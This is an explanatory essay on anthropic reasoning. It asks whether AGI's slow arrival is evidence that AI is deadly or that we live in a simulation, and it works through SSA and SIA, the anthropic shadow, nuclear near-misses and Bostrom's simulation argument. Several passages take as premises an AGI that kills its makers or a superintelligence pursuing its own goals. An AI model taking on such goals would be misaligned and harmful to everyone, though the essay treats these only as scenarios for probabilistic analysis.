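# Does the difficulty of building AI tell us that AI is dangerous, or that we live in a simulation?

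## The question and the ideas it rests on

Electronic computers have existed for about eighty years, and for most of that time nobody could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at virtually all mental work. AGI might have been easy enough for engineers to build within a few years of the first computers. Instead it has proved hard, requiring many decades of better hardware and better methods. The ordinary explanation is that intelligence is complicated and early computers were slow. Some people suspect that the delay is also a clue that AI is dangerous, and others that we live in a simulation.

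One conclusion is that AI is dangerous. Suppose that the first AGI ends human life soon after it is built (the danger hypothesis). Then in any world where AGI was easy to build, everyone died around 1950 or 1960. Only worlds where it was hard still have people in the 2020s, so anyone alive then must find that AI was hard. Suppose instead that people go on living after AGI (the safety hypothesis). Then people in the 2020s could also find that AI was easy. We find that AI was hard, so, on this reasoning, we should think the danger hypothesis more likely than we did before.

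The other conclusion, called the simulation hypothesis, is that somebody else is running us and our surroundings on a computer. Physics, engineering and mathematics limit how much anyone can compute, how fast and at what cost. These computing limits might have ruled out AGI permanently, or they might have let a machine from 1950 run it. If they only just allow AGI, that would be an odd coincidence in a world nobody designed, but less odd in one that somebody set up, perhaps to watch a civilization as it builds AI. This inference relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which simulated people may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.

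The reply is that neither conclusion follows from the difficulty of building AI. How hard AGI is to build depends on facts about algorithms, brains and chips, and those facts seem to have little to do with whether AGI would kill anyone. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so everyone who asks the question has survived, whichever hypothesis is true. Nobody knows what a simulator would want, either, and a technology that takes decades and a great deal of hardware is hardly strange enough to need a simulator to explain it.

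### Evidence that only survivors can collect

The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh. Every creature in the catch is longer than two inches, so the scientist concludes that the sea holds nothing smaller. But smaller creatures swim through the net, so the catch would look the same however many of them there were.

Anders Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* gives a wartime example of the same mistake. Officers counted the bullet holes on aircraft that came back from combat and wanted to know where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back to be counted.

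Eddington's scientist and Wald's officers were in no danger of falling through the net themselves. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them, and here the observer's own existence is the mesh. *The Anthropic Principle*, a website that accompanies Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, describes two filters on our data about the universe: the limits of our instruments, and the need for somebody to be there to have the data. Reasoning that takes the latter filter into account goes by the name of anthropic reasoning. (The word has no connection with the AI company Anthropic.)

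Sandberg works out how large the bias can be. A disaster strikes a young planet with probability P and, if it strikes, makes the planet uninhabitable with probability Q. Observers appear only on planets that the disaster missed or left habitable. If those observers meet and compare fossil records, they will find traces of the disaster on a share P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ) of their planets. If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.9, the disaster struck half of all planets, but the observers find traces of it on only one in eleven of theirs. Their estimate of P falls further below the true value as Q increases.

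It takes Bayes' rule to say how far a piece of evidence should move anyone's opinion. In its odds form the rule reads:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose a fisher thinks it equally likely that a lake holds only large fish and that half its fish are small, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The fisher catches five fish with a net that can hold fish of any size, and all five are large. This result was certain if the lake holds only large fish, but had a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, if half are small. The likelihood ratio is therefore 32, and the odds are now 32 to 1 that the lake holds only large fish.

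If the fisher uses Eddington's net, catching five large fish out of five is certain on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The sceptical reply is that finding ourselves alive doesn't change the odds either, because we could not have found ourselves dead.

However, a fisher who knew that a hundred fish had met the coarse net could learn something by counting the catch. It would be about fifty if the lake had small fish and a hundred if it didn't. So it matters whether the evidence is "the fish I caught are large" or "I caught this many". It is much less clear what to count when we reason about observers instead of fish, and philosophers have proposed rules that give different answers.

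### Two rules for counting observers

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers called your reference class, counting only those who actually exist. It follows that your probability of being among the first x per cent of these observers is x per cent. *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* uses this consequence as its starting point.

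The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. *The array size of the universe*, a post on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's website, describes this as the idea that we are twice as likely to exist in a universe with twice as many observers.

A coin-toss example shows how the two differ. Somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they create one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, they create ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. The rooms look alike from inside, and everyone knows the set-up. What probability should a person who wakes in one of these rooms give to heads?

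On SSA, with the created people as the reference class, the probability of heads is 1/2. Whichever way the coin fell, a random member of that class wakes up in a closed room, so waking up is no evidence about the coin. On SIA, tails is ten times as likely as heads because it creates ten times as many people in this situation, so the probability of heads is 1/11.

Then the door opens and the person sees that they are in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a probability of 1/10 if it landed tails, so the odds shift by a factor of ten towards heads. A follower of SSA raises their probability of heads from 1/2 to 10/11, and a follower of SIA raises theirs from 1/11 to 1/2.

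Both SSA and SIA have consequences that are hard to accept. Under SSA, a person becomes quite sure how a fair coin fell merely by learning that they came first. The doomsday argument uses the same reasoning. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a billion billion people will ever live, Sandberg calculates that the chance of our being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 million. Under SSA, this counts heavily against a long and populous future. SIA cancels the shift, but it favours any theory that contains more people simply because it contains more people. Bostrom's annotated *Preprint archive* lists a paper in which the physicist Ken Olum accepts this consequence and a reply in which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković reject it, and the dispute is still unresolved.

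SSA's answer also depends on which observers are in the reference class. Suppose a million bystanders live outside the rooms however the coin lands, and we include them in the class. A random member then has about a one in a million chance of waking in a room if the coin landed heads, and about ten in a million if it landed tails. Waking in a room now favours tails by nearly 10 to 1, so SSA gives almost the same answer as SIA, even though the coin and the rooms haven't changed.

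Choosing a reference class is even harder when some of the candidates are machines. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* describes two universes in which 10<sup>11</sup> humans live, build AGI and are killed by it. In one of them, the AGI is conscious and multiplies into 10<sup>50</sup> conscious machines. If those machines belong in our reference class, then under SSA the chance of being human in that universe is 1 in 10<sup>39</sup>, and we should conclude that we live in the other one. If they do not belong, being human is not evidence for either universe.

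### Fine-tuning, and three observations that get confused

Physicists call a universe fine-tuned for life when small changes to it would have left it lifeless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, arguments that our universe is fine-tuned aim to show that life could not have existed under the vast majority of other laws of nature, other values of the constants, or other conditions in the very early universe. Philosophers disagree about whether fine-tuning needs explaining, and about whether a multiverse would explain it. A multiverse is a large collection of real worlds that differ in their laws, constants or histories.

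Computing limits would likewise be fine-tuned for AI if only a narrow range of the limits that could have existed made AGI possible but difficult, and ours fell within that range. This is harder to support than the claim about life, because physicists can calculate roughly what stronger gravity would do to stars, but nobody can yet calculate the minimum computing power an AGI would need.

Informal guesses show how uncertain the computing power needed for AGI is. *AGI Fermi Paradox* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a user called jrincayc, ranks five computers, each about a thousand times as powerful as the one before: a Commodore 64, a Cray supercomputer, a Raspberry Pi 4B, IBM's Watson of 2011, and the supercomputer Frontier. The post more or less rules out the Commodore. According to the post, an AGI could probably run on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist's board, if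 the programming were clever enough, and Frontier could probably emulate a human brain directly. Frontier is about a million times as powerful as the Raspberry Pi. Because the requirement is so uncertain, the claim that our limits lie close to it is weak, even before considering where those limits are.

That claim is also easy to confuse with two others. The three claims are that AI did not come early, that computing limits lie near what AI needs, and that we live just before or during AI's arrival. Any of these could be true without the others. AI could have come late because nobody had the right ideas, in a world whose physics allows vastly more computing than AI requires. Or chips could have stopped improving in 1960 at a level just sufficient for AGI, and a lucky programmer could have written an AGI that year. The limits would then lie very near the requirement, yet AI would have been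 easy to build. A programmer in 1985 and a historian in 2300 could both report that AI did not come early, without either of them living through its arrival.

The two inferences rest on different ideas from this set. The inference to danger depends only on AI arriving late. The inference to simulation, in the form given above, depends on the limits being close to the requirement. A separate argument for simulation starts from our place in time. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* compares the tiny chance that a random one of the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived would be involved in AI with the chance that a simulated person would be, which the post takes to be high. This comparison does not depend on how hard AI was to build. Evidence against one of these arguments may therefore not affect another.

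### Where the argument comes from

The argument that the difficulty of building AI is evidence of its danger appears to have no standard paper. People have made it in forum comments, most of them a few lines long. A related paper, Pereira's *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses anthropic reasoning to argue instead that superintelligent AI is less likely ever to exist.

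The idea predates the forums. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec sketched a story, which Sandberg retells, about physicists whose new particle accelerator will not start. Fuses blow, the power fails, and janitors trip over cables. Eventually the physicists realize that the machine destroys the universe whenever it runs, so only the worlds where it breaks down still have physicists in them. Sandberg lets P be the probability that running the machine is safe and Q the probability that a fault stops it. Then a fault saved a share (1 − P)Q/(P + (1 − P)Q) of the surviving worlds. If P and Q are both 1 per cent, that is about half of them. Sandberg also points out that this reasoning can count against danger, because the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had some odd breakdowns, but far fewer than one would expect if it were likely to destroy the world.

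A comment under *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) applies the accelerator argument to AGI. The LessWrong post is about a self-modifying program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s and whose code he never released. Commenters wondered why AI had stalled since then. One offered an anthropic explanation, which they called silly, that in worlds where AI did not stagnate, the reader is dead. Another had simply found the stagnation reassuring, because a field making no progress was not about to produce a catastrophe.

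D_Malik proposed much the same idea under *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, a post requesting ideas for a science fiction story. If every strong AI instantly kills everyone, people will only find themselves in worlds where each attempt to build one mysteriously fails. One reader asked whether this was gibberish, and another called it clever and explained the reasoning. Someone objected in a separate comment that the idea didn't explain why the universe is not already full of strong AIs.

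*AGI Fermi Paradox* is the fullest statement found. It asks where all the AGIs are, given that the hardware seems good enough, and lists five possible answers: nobody has programmed one yet, they are hiding, something is preventing them, they are almost always deadly, or computers are still too weak. Elsewhere, jrincayc predicts that if AGI is very likely to kill people, and history branches as some interpretations of quantum mechanics have it, survivors should see repeated "AI winters", slumps that set in whenever the technology gets close. A sceptic replied under the post that there was no puzzle, because building an AGI is difficult and people were still working on it.

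The closest thing to a worked inference is in another LessWrong thread, *Size of the smallest recursively self improving AI*. The original poster asked how small a program could be and still set off runaway self-improvement, and whether mainstream AI's failure to produce one put a lower bound on its size. A commenter called this reasoning dangerous, because if mainstream AI had succeeded, nobody would be here to ask. Another wondered why, in that case, we are modern people in an unlikely universe and not cave dwellers in a likely one. In a further comment, someone argued that worlds that end in unfriendly AI (AI that destroys its makers) also contain people, but only earlier ones. If unfriendly AI is hard to develop, late people make up a larger share of everyone who ever lives, so the commenter concluded that "the fact that you're a late person suggests unfriendly AI is hard".

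Both counting rules support that step, because if AI were easy to build and deadly, nobody would be alive in the 2020s to be counted. But the commenter assumed that AI is deadly and concluded that it is hard to build, whereas the argument for danger starts from the difficulty and infers that AI is deadly. Under Bayes' rule, this second inference does not follow from the first alone. It also requires a comparison with worlds where AGI is safe, which can be made using a model with just two levels of difficulty.

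## The case that hard AI is a sign of danger

In its strongest form, the argument for danger is something like this:

1. Many worlds exist. AGI is easy to build in some of them and hard in others.
2. If AGI is dangerous, it kills everyone in the easy worlds within a few years of their first computers.
3. So if AGI is dangerous, everyone who is alive eighty years after the first computers lives in a hard world.
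4. If AGI is safe, people are also alive at that date in the easy worlds.
5. We are alive at about that date and find that AI is hard. This was certain if AGI is dangerous and less than certain if it is safe, so it is evidence of danger.

The worlds could be distant planets, branches of a quantum history or universes in a multiverse, but they have to be real, not merely possible. If there are many real worlds and AGI is hard to build in some of them, somebody is alive at our date whether or not AGI kills people. A supporter of the argument can then say that the existence of such people is no evidence about whether AGI kills people, and that only what they observe can be.

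Danger, unlike difficulty, does not vary in this argument. AGI kills its makers in every world that builds it, or in none.

### The two-difficulty model

Suppose there are 100 worlds with equal populations, and AI is hard to build in a share h of them and easy in the rest. If h is 0.2, AI is hard in 20 worlds and easy in 80. Eighty years after the first computer in each world, the easy worlds have had AGI for decades, while the hard worlds still have none.

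If the danger hypothesis is true, the 80 easy worlds are empty by then. The only people left are in the 20 hard worlds, and all of them see no AGI. If the safety hypothesis is true, all 100 worlds still have people in them, and only 20 in every 100 of those people see no AGI. The likelihood ratio is therefore

1 / h = 1 / 0.2 = 5

in favour of danger. Someone who began with even odds should now have odds of 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83 per cent. Someone who began by giving danger only a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent.

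The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The ratio is 100 if one world in a hundred is hard, and 2 if half of them are. Someone who always expected intelligence to take many decades to build, and would set h at 0.95, gets a ratio of 1.05 and learns almost nothing. So the argument is strongest for people who are surprised that AI was hard.

The model also compares us only with people living at the same date, and the answer can change if earlier people count too. A commenter on *Size of the smallest recursively self improving AI* objected to similar reasoning because they saw no reason to take our stage of civilization as given.

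### When AGI is only sometimes fatal

Few people think that AGI is certain to kill everyone, so it is worth replacing the danger hypothesis with a probability. Let d be the probability that AGI kills everyone in a world that builds it. All the hard worlds still have people in them at year eighty, and so does a share 1 − d of the easy ones. Among the people who are alive, the share who see no AGI is

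h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − d))

If d is 0.5, 40 of the 80 easy worlds survive, as do all 20 hard ones. One third of the surviving worlds have no AGI, compared with one fifth if AGI is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1.67. If we start with even odds between "AGI kills half the time" and "AGI is safe", the probability of the first rises to 62.5 per cent.

| Probability that AGI kills everyone (d) | Share of survivors who see no AGI | Likelihood ratio against safety |
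|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 3.57 |
| 1 | 100% | 5 |

Most of the effect comes from values of d close to 1. When d is moderate, making hard worlds rarer does not raise the ratio much, because the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − d). If AGI kills half the time, the ratio stays below 2 even if only one world in a million is hard. Someone who initially thinks every value of d is equally likely has an average estimate of 0.5. With h = 0.2, the update raises that average to about 0.63, a much smaller shift than going from 50 to 83 per cent.

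### The anthropic shadow

The most similar academic argument is about asteroids and volcanoes. Scientists often estimate the frequency of natural disasters from the traces they have left on Earth. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that such estimates are too low for the worst disasters. The paper uses "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of the record that we cannot see because disasters there would have removed the observers. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because nobody would be here to look for it.

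Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe in the human past, such as the eruption of the supervolcano Toba about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. The arithmetic is that of Sandberg's planets, except that Q now stands for the probability that humans survive. If P is again the probability that the catastrophe happens, a share PQ / (1 − P + PQ) of surviving histories contain it. Anyone who mistakes this share for P gets an estimate that is too low by a factor of

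(1 − P + PQ) / Q

If a Toba-sized eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years and humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it, the true probability of the eruption is 5.5 times the estimate from the historical record. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

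The graded version of the two-difficulty model uses the same formula with different letters. If the "catastrophe" is the early arrival of AGI, with probability P = 0.8, and people survive it half the time, so Q = 0.5, then two thirds of survivors have an early AGI in their past and one third do not.

Physicists have already had a version of this dispute. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth by disturbing the vacuum of space. They found the risk negligible, because the Earth and Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of far more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival doesn't show the risk is low, because we would find the Earth intact however often such disasters happened elsewhere. Max Tegmark and Bostrom later found evidence that avoids this problem. The Earth formed relatively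 late among planets of its type, and if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. They put the rate below one in a billion per year within the Milky Way.

The post *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* makes a similar complaint in the public debate about AI. It says that the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that AI is probably safe because people overestimated the risks of earlier technologies, but that this comparison includes only technologies that turned out to be safe.

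But these corrections only remove a reason to feel safe. The argument from hard AI goes further, because it is meant to give us a reason to think we are in danger. In the shadow paper's simplest model, we know how deadly an event is and correct our estimate of how often it happens. In the argument about AI, we assume how common easy worlds are and try to infer how deadly AGI is.

A more general model in the same paper casts doubt on this inference. There are N occasions for disaster. On each one a disaster happens with probability α and, if it happens, kills everyone with probability β. The probability that observers exist and have k disasters in their past is

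C(N, k) α<sup>k</sup> (1 − α)<sup>N−k</sup> (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k occasions brought a disaster. Suppose that all values of α and β are equally likely to begin with. Observers who find two disasters in four occasions can conclude that disasters are not usually fatal, and their average estimate of β falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If they find none, the factor containing β equals 1. Ćirković and colleagues say that in this case we have no information about how dangerous the disasters are.

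A history without early AGI is a record of this empty kind, so their formula does not support the 5-to-1 result. The answers differ because their formula includes the probability that the observers survived, which the two-difficulty model leaves out. The paper lists AI among human-made risks, but it is mostly about natural ones, and it warns that we can generally learn little from deep history about hazards that humans create.

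### Nuclear near-misses

Nuclear war is a human-made hazard with a much richer record. In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed starts from a familiar objection to the fine-tuning argument for God, which is that if there are many universes, some will suit life by chance, and observers will find themselves in one of those. Reed argues that the existence of many worlds would equally undermine the belief that nuclear weapons must be fairly safe because they have not yet caused a global catastrophe.

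The forum version of the paper, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, describes four occasions on which luck seems to have mattered:

- In 1961 an American bomber crashed in North Carolina with two partly armed nuclear bombs on board.
- In 1962 the crew of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov opposed it.
- In 1980 somebody dropped a wrench onto a missile in Arkansas. The fuel exploded and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo.
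- In 1995 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had to decide whether a research rocket launched from Norway was an attack.

Reed treats each of these as a coin toss, which gives a 6.25 per cent chance of getting through all four. To account for thousands of lesser accidents and the risk of deliberate war as well, Reed supposes, for the sake of argument, a 95 per cent chance of global catastrophe before 2020.

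To find out what people would then see, we have to count people instead of worlds. Let X be the share of worlds that have had a nuclear catastrophe, and let A and B be the average populations of worlds with and without one. The share of people who have a catastrophe in their past is

Y = AX / (AX + B(1 − X))

Suppose that the war kills 95 per cent of people and happens in half of all worlds. Only about 5 per cent of the people alive in the 2020s would then live in a world where the war had happened. It would have to happen in more than about 95 per cent of worlds before most people lived in such a world. This is the graded formula again, with A/B as the fraction of people who survive. Reed is about 60 per cent sure that there are many worlds with nuclear deterrence and that most of them failed to avoid catastrophe for as long as ours has.

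The coin tosses are guesses, but the near-misses are evidence of a kind that the argument about AI lacks. We can study the missile in Arkansas and ask engineers how close it came to a nuclear explosion. Nobody knows of a program from 1960 that came similarly close to being an AGI. If historians found several, we would have direct reason to think that easy AI was a real possibility and that we were lucky to avoid it.

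Selection also hides only the disasters that kill a large share of the people who would have reported them. One bomb exploding in North Carolina might not have started a world war, in which case nearly everyone on Earth would have lived to remember it. The anthropic shadow does not explain why our record contains no such accidental nuclear explosion. Nor could it hide an AGI that killed a million people in 1970.

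### Recent arguments about AI

The same reasoning can apply to how AI systems are designed instead of when they are built. If a superintelligence with its own goals nearly always kills everyone, and building one takes much less computing power than companies already use, then our survival would need a more lasting explanation than repeated luck. Perhaps the early breakthroughs happened to produce language models, which learn to predict text, instead of systems built to pursue goals. Most survivors would live in worlds where research went that way, so they should not be surprised to find that theirs did.

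This argument works only if the goal-seeking designs would have killed everyone already. If they needed another ten years to become dangerous, worlds that had chosen them would have as many people today as ours does, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. In the graded formula, d therefore has to be the probability that AGI has killed everyone by the date when people look, not the probability that it eventually will. A more direct check is to read the history of AI and see whether researchers narrowly missed building something lethal or had a lasting reason not to.

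akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the idea to events that have not happened yet. The post relies on the strong self-sampling assumption, a variant of SSA that samples moments of experience, past, present and future, instead of whole observers. If some worlds survive and go on to contain vast numbers of observers who remember or simulate their past, most moments like ours belong to the history of those worlds. So we probably live in a world that makes it.

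If AGI is also close, dangerous and hard to make safe, something will have to delay it. According to akarlin, the most likely causes of delay are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and a biological attack involving AI that turns the world against the technology. A conventional war might delay AGI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. The post also suggests that Taiwan's unlikely rise as a chip producer may be a sign of the shadow. It concedes that the theory could be false, that AGI could be safe without special effort, and that AGI could be many decades away.

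The commenter avturchin, who is sympathetic to the idea, replied to akarlin that five years would be far too short. The survivors of the war would have to live long enough, without building AGI, to greatly outnumber everyone who came before, which might take a thousand years. Another commenter thought the whole theory was a belief in magic under a new name. The theory is weaker than the argument about the past, because we know we have survived until now but don't know that we will survive AGI. Future survivors count as evidence today only under the strong self-sampling assumption.

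In *embee's Shortform*, embee asked whether other LessWrong users felt that people had probably failed at alignment, the task of making AI do what its makers intend, but would survive "for weird anthropic reasons". A commenter suggested that survivors are more likely to be in a world where alignment is easy. Somebody objected that the ease of alignment would be a logical fact rather than an accident of history. Survivors might expect to find that a war had delayed AI, since wars happen in only some worlds, but they could not expect easier mathematics, which is the same in every world. The objector allowed that researchers in some worlds might stumble on an approach that makes alignment easy.

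The same distinction matters for the difficulty of AGI. Survival can select for worlds in which nobody had the right idea in 1960, but it can select for worlds in which the best possible algorithm needs more computation only if that requirement varies between worlds.

### What the argument needs

Hard AI is evidence of danger only if the difficulty of building AI varies between real worlds. If AGI is hard in all of them, h is 1 and everyone at our date sees the same thing under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Whether the difficulty varies depends on how much of it comes from mathematics and physics and how much from accidents of research.

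AGI also has to be lethal enough to kill everyone in the easy worlds before our date. A one in two chance of extinction gives a ratio of at most 2, and an AGI that kills no one for a century gives no evidence. The danger must also be the same in every world. Suppose that AGI is deadly in 50 of the 100 worlds and harmless in the other 50, and that it is hard to build in one-fifth of each group. Ten deadly worlds and ten harmless ones then contain people who see no AGI, so those people have no more reason to think they live in a deadly world than in a harmless one.

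The argument also has to take our survival as given. In the two-difficulty model, we count only people alive at year eighty and compare what they find. If AGI is dangerous, a world has only a one in five chance of still having people by then. We leave that chance out of the comparison, and including it would cancel the factor of five.

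## The case that computing limits are a sign of simulation

The arguments for simulation from our place in time and from the limits on computing are both weak unless simulated worlds are common, so the case starts with Bostrom's simulation argument.

### Bostrom's argument

The argument, which Bostrom published in 2003, concerns civilizations advanced enough to simulate their own history in detail, including conscious people who cannot tell that their world is a simulation. Bostrom calls this stage "posthuman". If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people with lives like ours is

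f<sub>P</sub> · f<sub>I</sub> · N / (f<sub>P</sub> · f<sub>I</sub> · N + 1)

Here f<sub>P</sub> is the share of civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, f<sub>I</sub> is the share of posthuman civilizations that want to run such simulations, and N is the average number of simulations each of those interested civilizations runs. The 1 stands for a civilization's own, unsimulated history.

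If f<sub>P</sub> is 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 civilizations become posthuman. If f<sub>I</sub> is 0.01, one of those 100 runs simulations. If N is a million, there are a million simulated histories and 1,000 real ones, so 99.9 per cent of people are simulated.

A million may even be too low. Gwern's *Simulation Inferences* repeats Bostrom's rough estimates that simulating the history of a world like ours takes between 10<sup>33</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> operations and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. By these estimates, the computer could simulate at least a million such histories every second.

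With N that large, the simulated share is close to 1 unless f<sub>P</sub> or f<sub>I</sub> is tiny. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization becomes posthuman, almost no posthuman civilization runs these simulations, or we almost certainly live in one. The step from "nearly everyone like us is simulated" to "we probably are" resembles the self-sampling assumption, but it applies only to people whose experiences don't reveal whether they are simulated. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability", declines to put a number on it, and says that people who find one of the three options obvious are mostly overconfident.

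The options compete, so evidence for one counts against the others. Bostrom says that if we learned that nearly every advanced civilization destroys itself, we should think it less likely that we live in a simulation. The danger hypothesis therefore competes with the simulation hypothesis, because if every first AGI kills its makers, no civilization's own people survive to simulate their ancestors. But the AGI or someone else could still simulate them. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that human extinction would not stop an alien civilization from simulating humans, although it would suggest that alien civilizations are fragile too.

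### Why simulators might choose our time

The timing argument assumes that simulators run some periods far more often than others, and that they care most about the period when AI arrives. If they always ran whole histories, a medieval farmer would be as likely to live in a simulation as a programmer today, so our date would not be evidence that we live in a simulation.

In his talk *Why Now?* (2012), Jaan Tallinn, who helped launch Skype, describes one reason a superintelligence might run simulations. Sending signals across space would be slow and wasteful, and parts of the universe would be out of reach. If it wanted to communicate with other superintelligences, it could simulate them instead. It would not know which ones existed, so it would have to search through the possible ones.

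The simulator would avoid computing a shared past twice by running one history until a superintelligence appears, then going back a step, changing something and running that step again. Next it would go back two steps and do the same. The histories branch like a tree, and the number of simulated moments rises exponentially as the superintelligence's appearance gets closer.

If the number of branches doubles every year, half of all simulated years fall in the last year before superintelligence, and 99.9 per cent fall in the last ten. Only about one simulated moment in a thousand comes earlier, so Tallinn's audience in 2012 was already in an unlikely position. Faster branching makes this worse. If the branches doubled every day, nearly everyone in the tree would be within days of the end. The tree therefore explains why somebody might live near the arrival of superintelligence, but it poorly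 explains why they would have decades to think about it.

*Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* suggests a less extreme search. An AI that wanted to know what other AIs are like would run many slightly different histories, and would most often repeat the thoughts that most affected the result. The first people who tried to influence what AI would be like would then get the most simulated time. The post acknowledges that the part about motives is shaky. Turchin and colleagues argue that any civilization that sees no aliens has a different motive, to learn how other civilizations turn out by simulating them. They expect simulations of the first AGI's origin to be among the most common, and most of these to end soon after the AGI appears, when they have served their purpose.

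In Bayes' rule, all of this affects one number, the chance that a simulated person lives on the threshold of AI. Suppose that we start with odds of 1 to 99 on living in a simulation. Let the chance of being on the threshold be one in a million for an unsimulated person and one in a thousand for a simulated one. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the new odds are

(1 / 99) × 1,000 ≈ 10.1

which is a probability of about 91 per cent.

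The figure of one in a thousand is a guess about what simulators would want to simulate. If it were one in 100,000, the probability that we live in a simulation would rise from 1 per cent to only 9 per cent. If simulators mostly preferred ancient Rome, the figure could be below one in a million, and the date at which we live would be evidence that we do not live in a simulation.

The one-in-a-million figure fits only a group of about 100,000 people out of the 100 billion who have ever lived, which might describe those who work on AI. For everyone else alive today, the evidence is just the date. Roughly 8 billion people are alive now, or 8 per cent of that total, so the likelihood ratio for the date alone cannot exceed 12.5, even if every simulated person lives in our time. That ratio would raise the probability that we live in a simulation from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Tallinn makes our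 time look much rarer by comparing it with a future at least a trillion trillion times longer than the past, but the result then depends on how many observers that future contains and whether we should count them.

Timing also adds little if Bostrom's numbers are right. In the example with a million simulations, the medieval farmer should already be 99.9 per cent sure of living in one. The date matters most to someone who thinks simulations of whole histories are rare but simulations of the approach to AI are not.

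### Could a chess champion argue the same way?

Somebody has to be the world chess champion, even in an ordinary world. Whoever it is could still reason that being that one person in 8 billion would be an astonishing coincidence in an ordinary world, but not in a simulation made by chess enthusiasts. A commenter on *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* makes the point with a number drawn at random from an enormous range. Whichever number comes up was very unlikely, but it is no surprise when it does. Another commenter added that everyone is special by the standards of their own beliefs.

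One reply in the thread was that some features stand out even from a distance. Someone looking down on the world before being assigned a life in it would notice the people who shape the most consequential event in its history, but not a man for being called Alex. Bostrom also suggests that simulators may find extremely famous people more interesting than the rest of us, and may fill in the crowd with figures who have no experiences. That would give famous people an extra reason to suspect they live in a simulation, though Bostrom calls the epistemology of such reasoning "murky".

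To put numbers on the objection, suppose history contains a thousand striking roles, such as inventing writing or leading an empire, each as rare as working on AI, and we have no idea which one simulators like best. There is then a one in a thousand chance that they favour AI, in which case a simulated person has a one in a thousand chance of working on it. Otherwise the chance is about one in a million, the same as for people who aren't simulated. The average chance for a simulated person is therefore about two in a million. This reduces the likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 2, so the probability of living in a simulation rises from 1 per cent to only 2 per cent.

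The ratio would be about 500 if we had a reason, independent of finding ourselves here, to give AI an even chance of being the favourite. We have some reason of this kind. AI is a better candidate than chess because anyone who can simulate whole societies has probably built an AGI or is one, and might well care how other AGIs begin.

But a superintelligence could be interested in AI without having a reason to create people like us. One commenter under the post could not see why it would waste so much effort on entire, inefficient minds. Engineers simulate aircraft without simulating every molecule in the wing. A superintelligence might likewise use a rough model of human society, with nobody conscious in it, to predict what kind of AI humans would build. So even if it were strongly interested in AI, it might create very few observers living just before AI is built.

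### Why simulators might limit computing

The other inference starts from the limits on computing, so it has more to do with the difficulty of AI. Bostrom explains that simulators can fake most of a world by leaving out whatever is very small or very far away and filling in the details only when somebody looks, much as video games do.

A computer inside the simulation is harder to fake. If somebody uses one to multiply two large numbers and then checks the answer, the answer has to be right, so the simulators must do the multiplication too. Gwern suggests that the inhabitants could deliberately increase the amount of computation the simulators must do, for example by running every possible program a few steps at a time. There is no general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do without running it. The simulators therefore have a better reason to limit computers than to limit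 the number of stars.

Simulators would need the most computing power if simulated people ran simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might do the same. Bostrom replies that simulators could prevent a civilization from using too much computing power, or end the simulation shortly after the civilization began to. If they did, most civilizations might live in simulations and never run any, unless the simulators' own world allows infinite computation.

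Such a limit might look like a law of nature to people inside the simulation. Turchin and colleagues cite Whitworth's argument that limited processing power best explains features of our physics such as the speed of light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible traces of alien technology, lists other signs people might look for, including the effects of a finite grid, rounding errors in physical laws, and shortcuts that save resources. Bostrom doubts that we would find any, because a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be a very wasteful way to simulate people, and simulators able to create us could also correct their mistakes or edit our memories of them.

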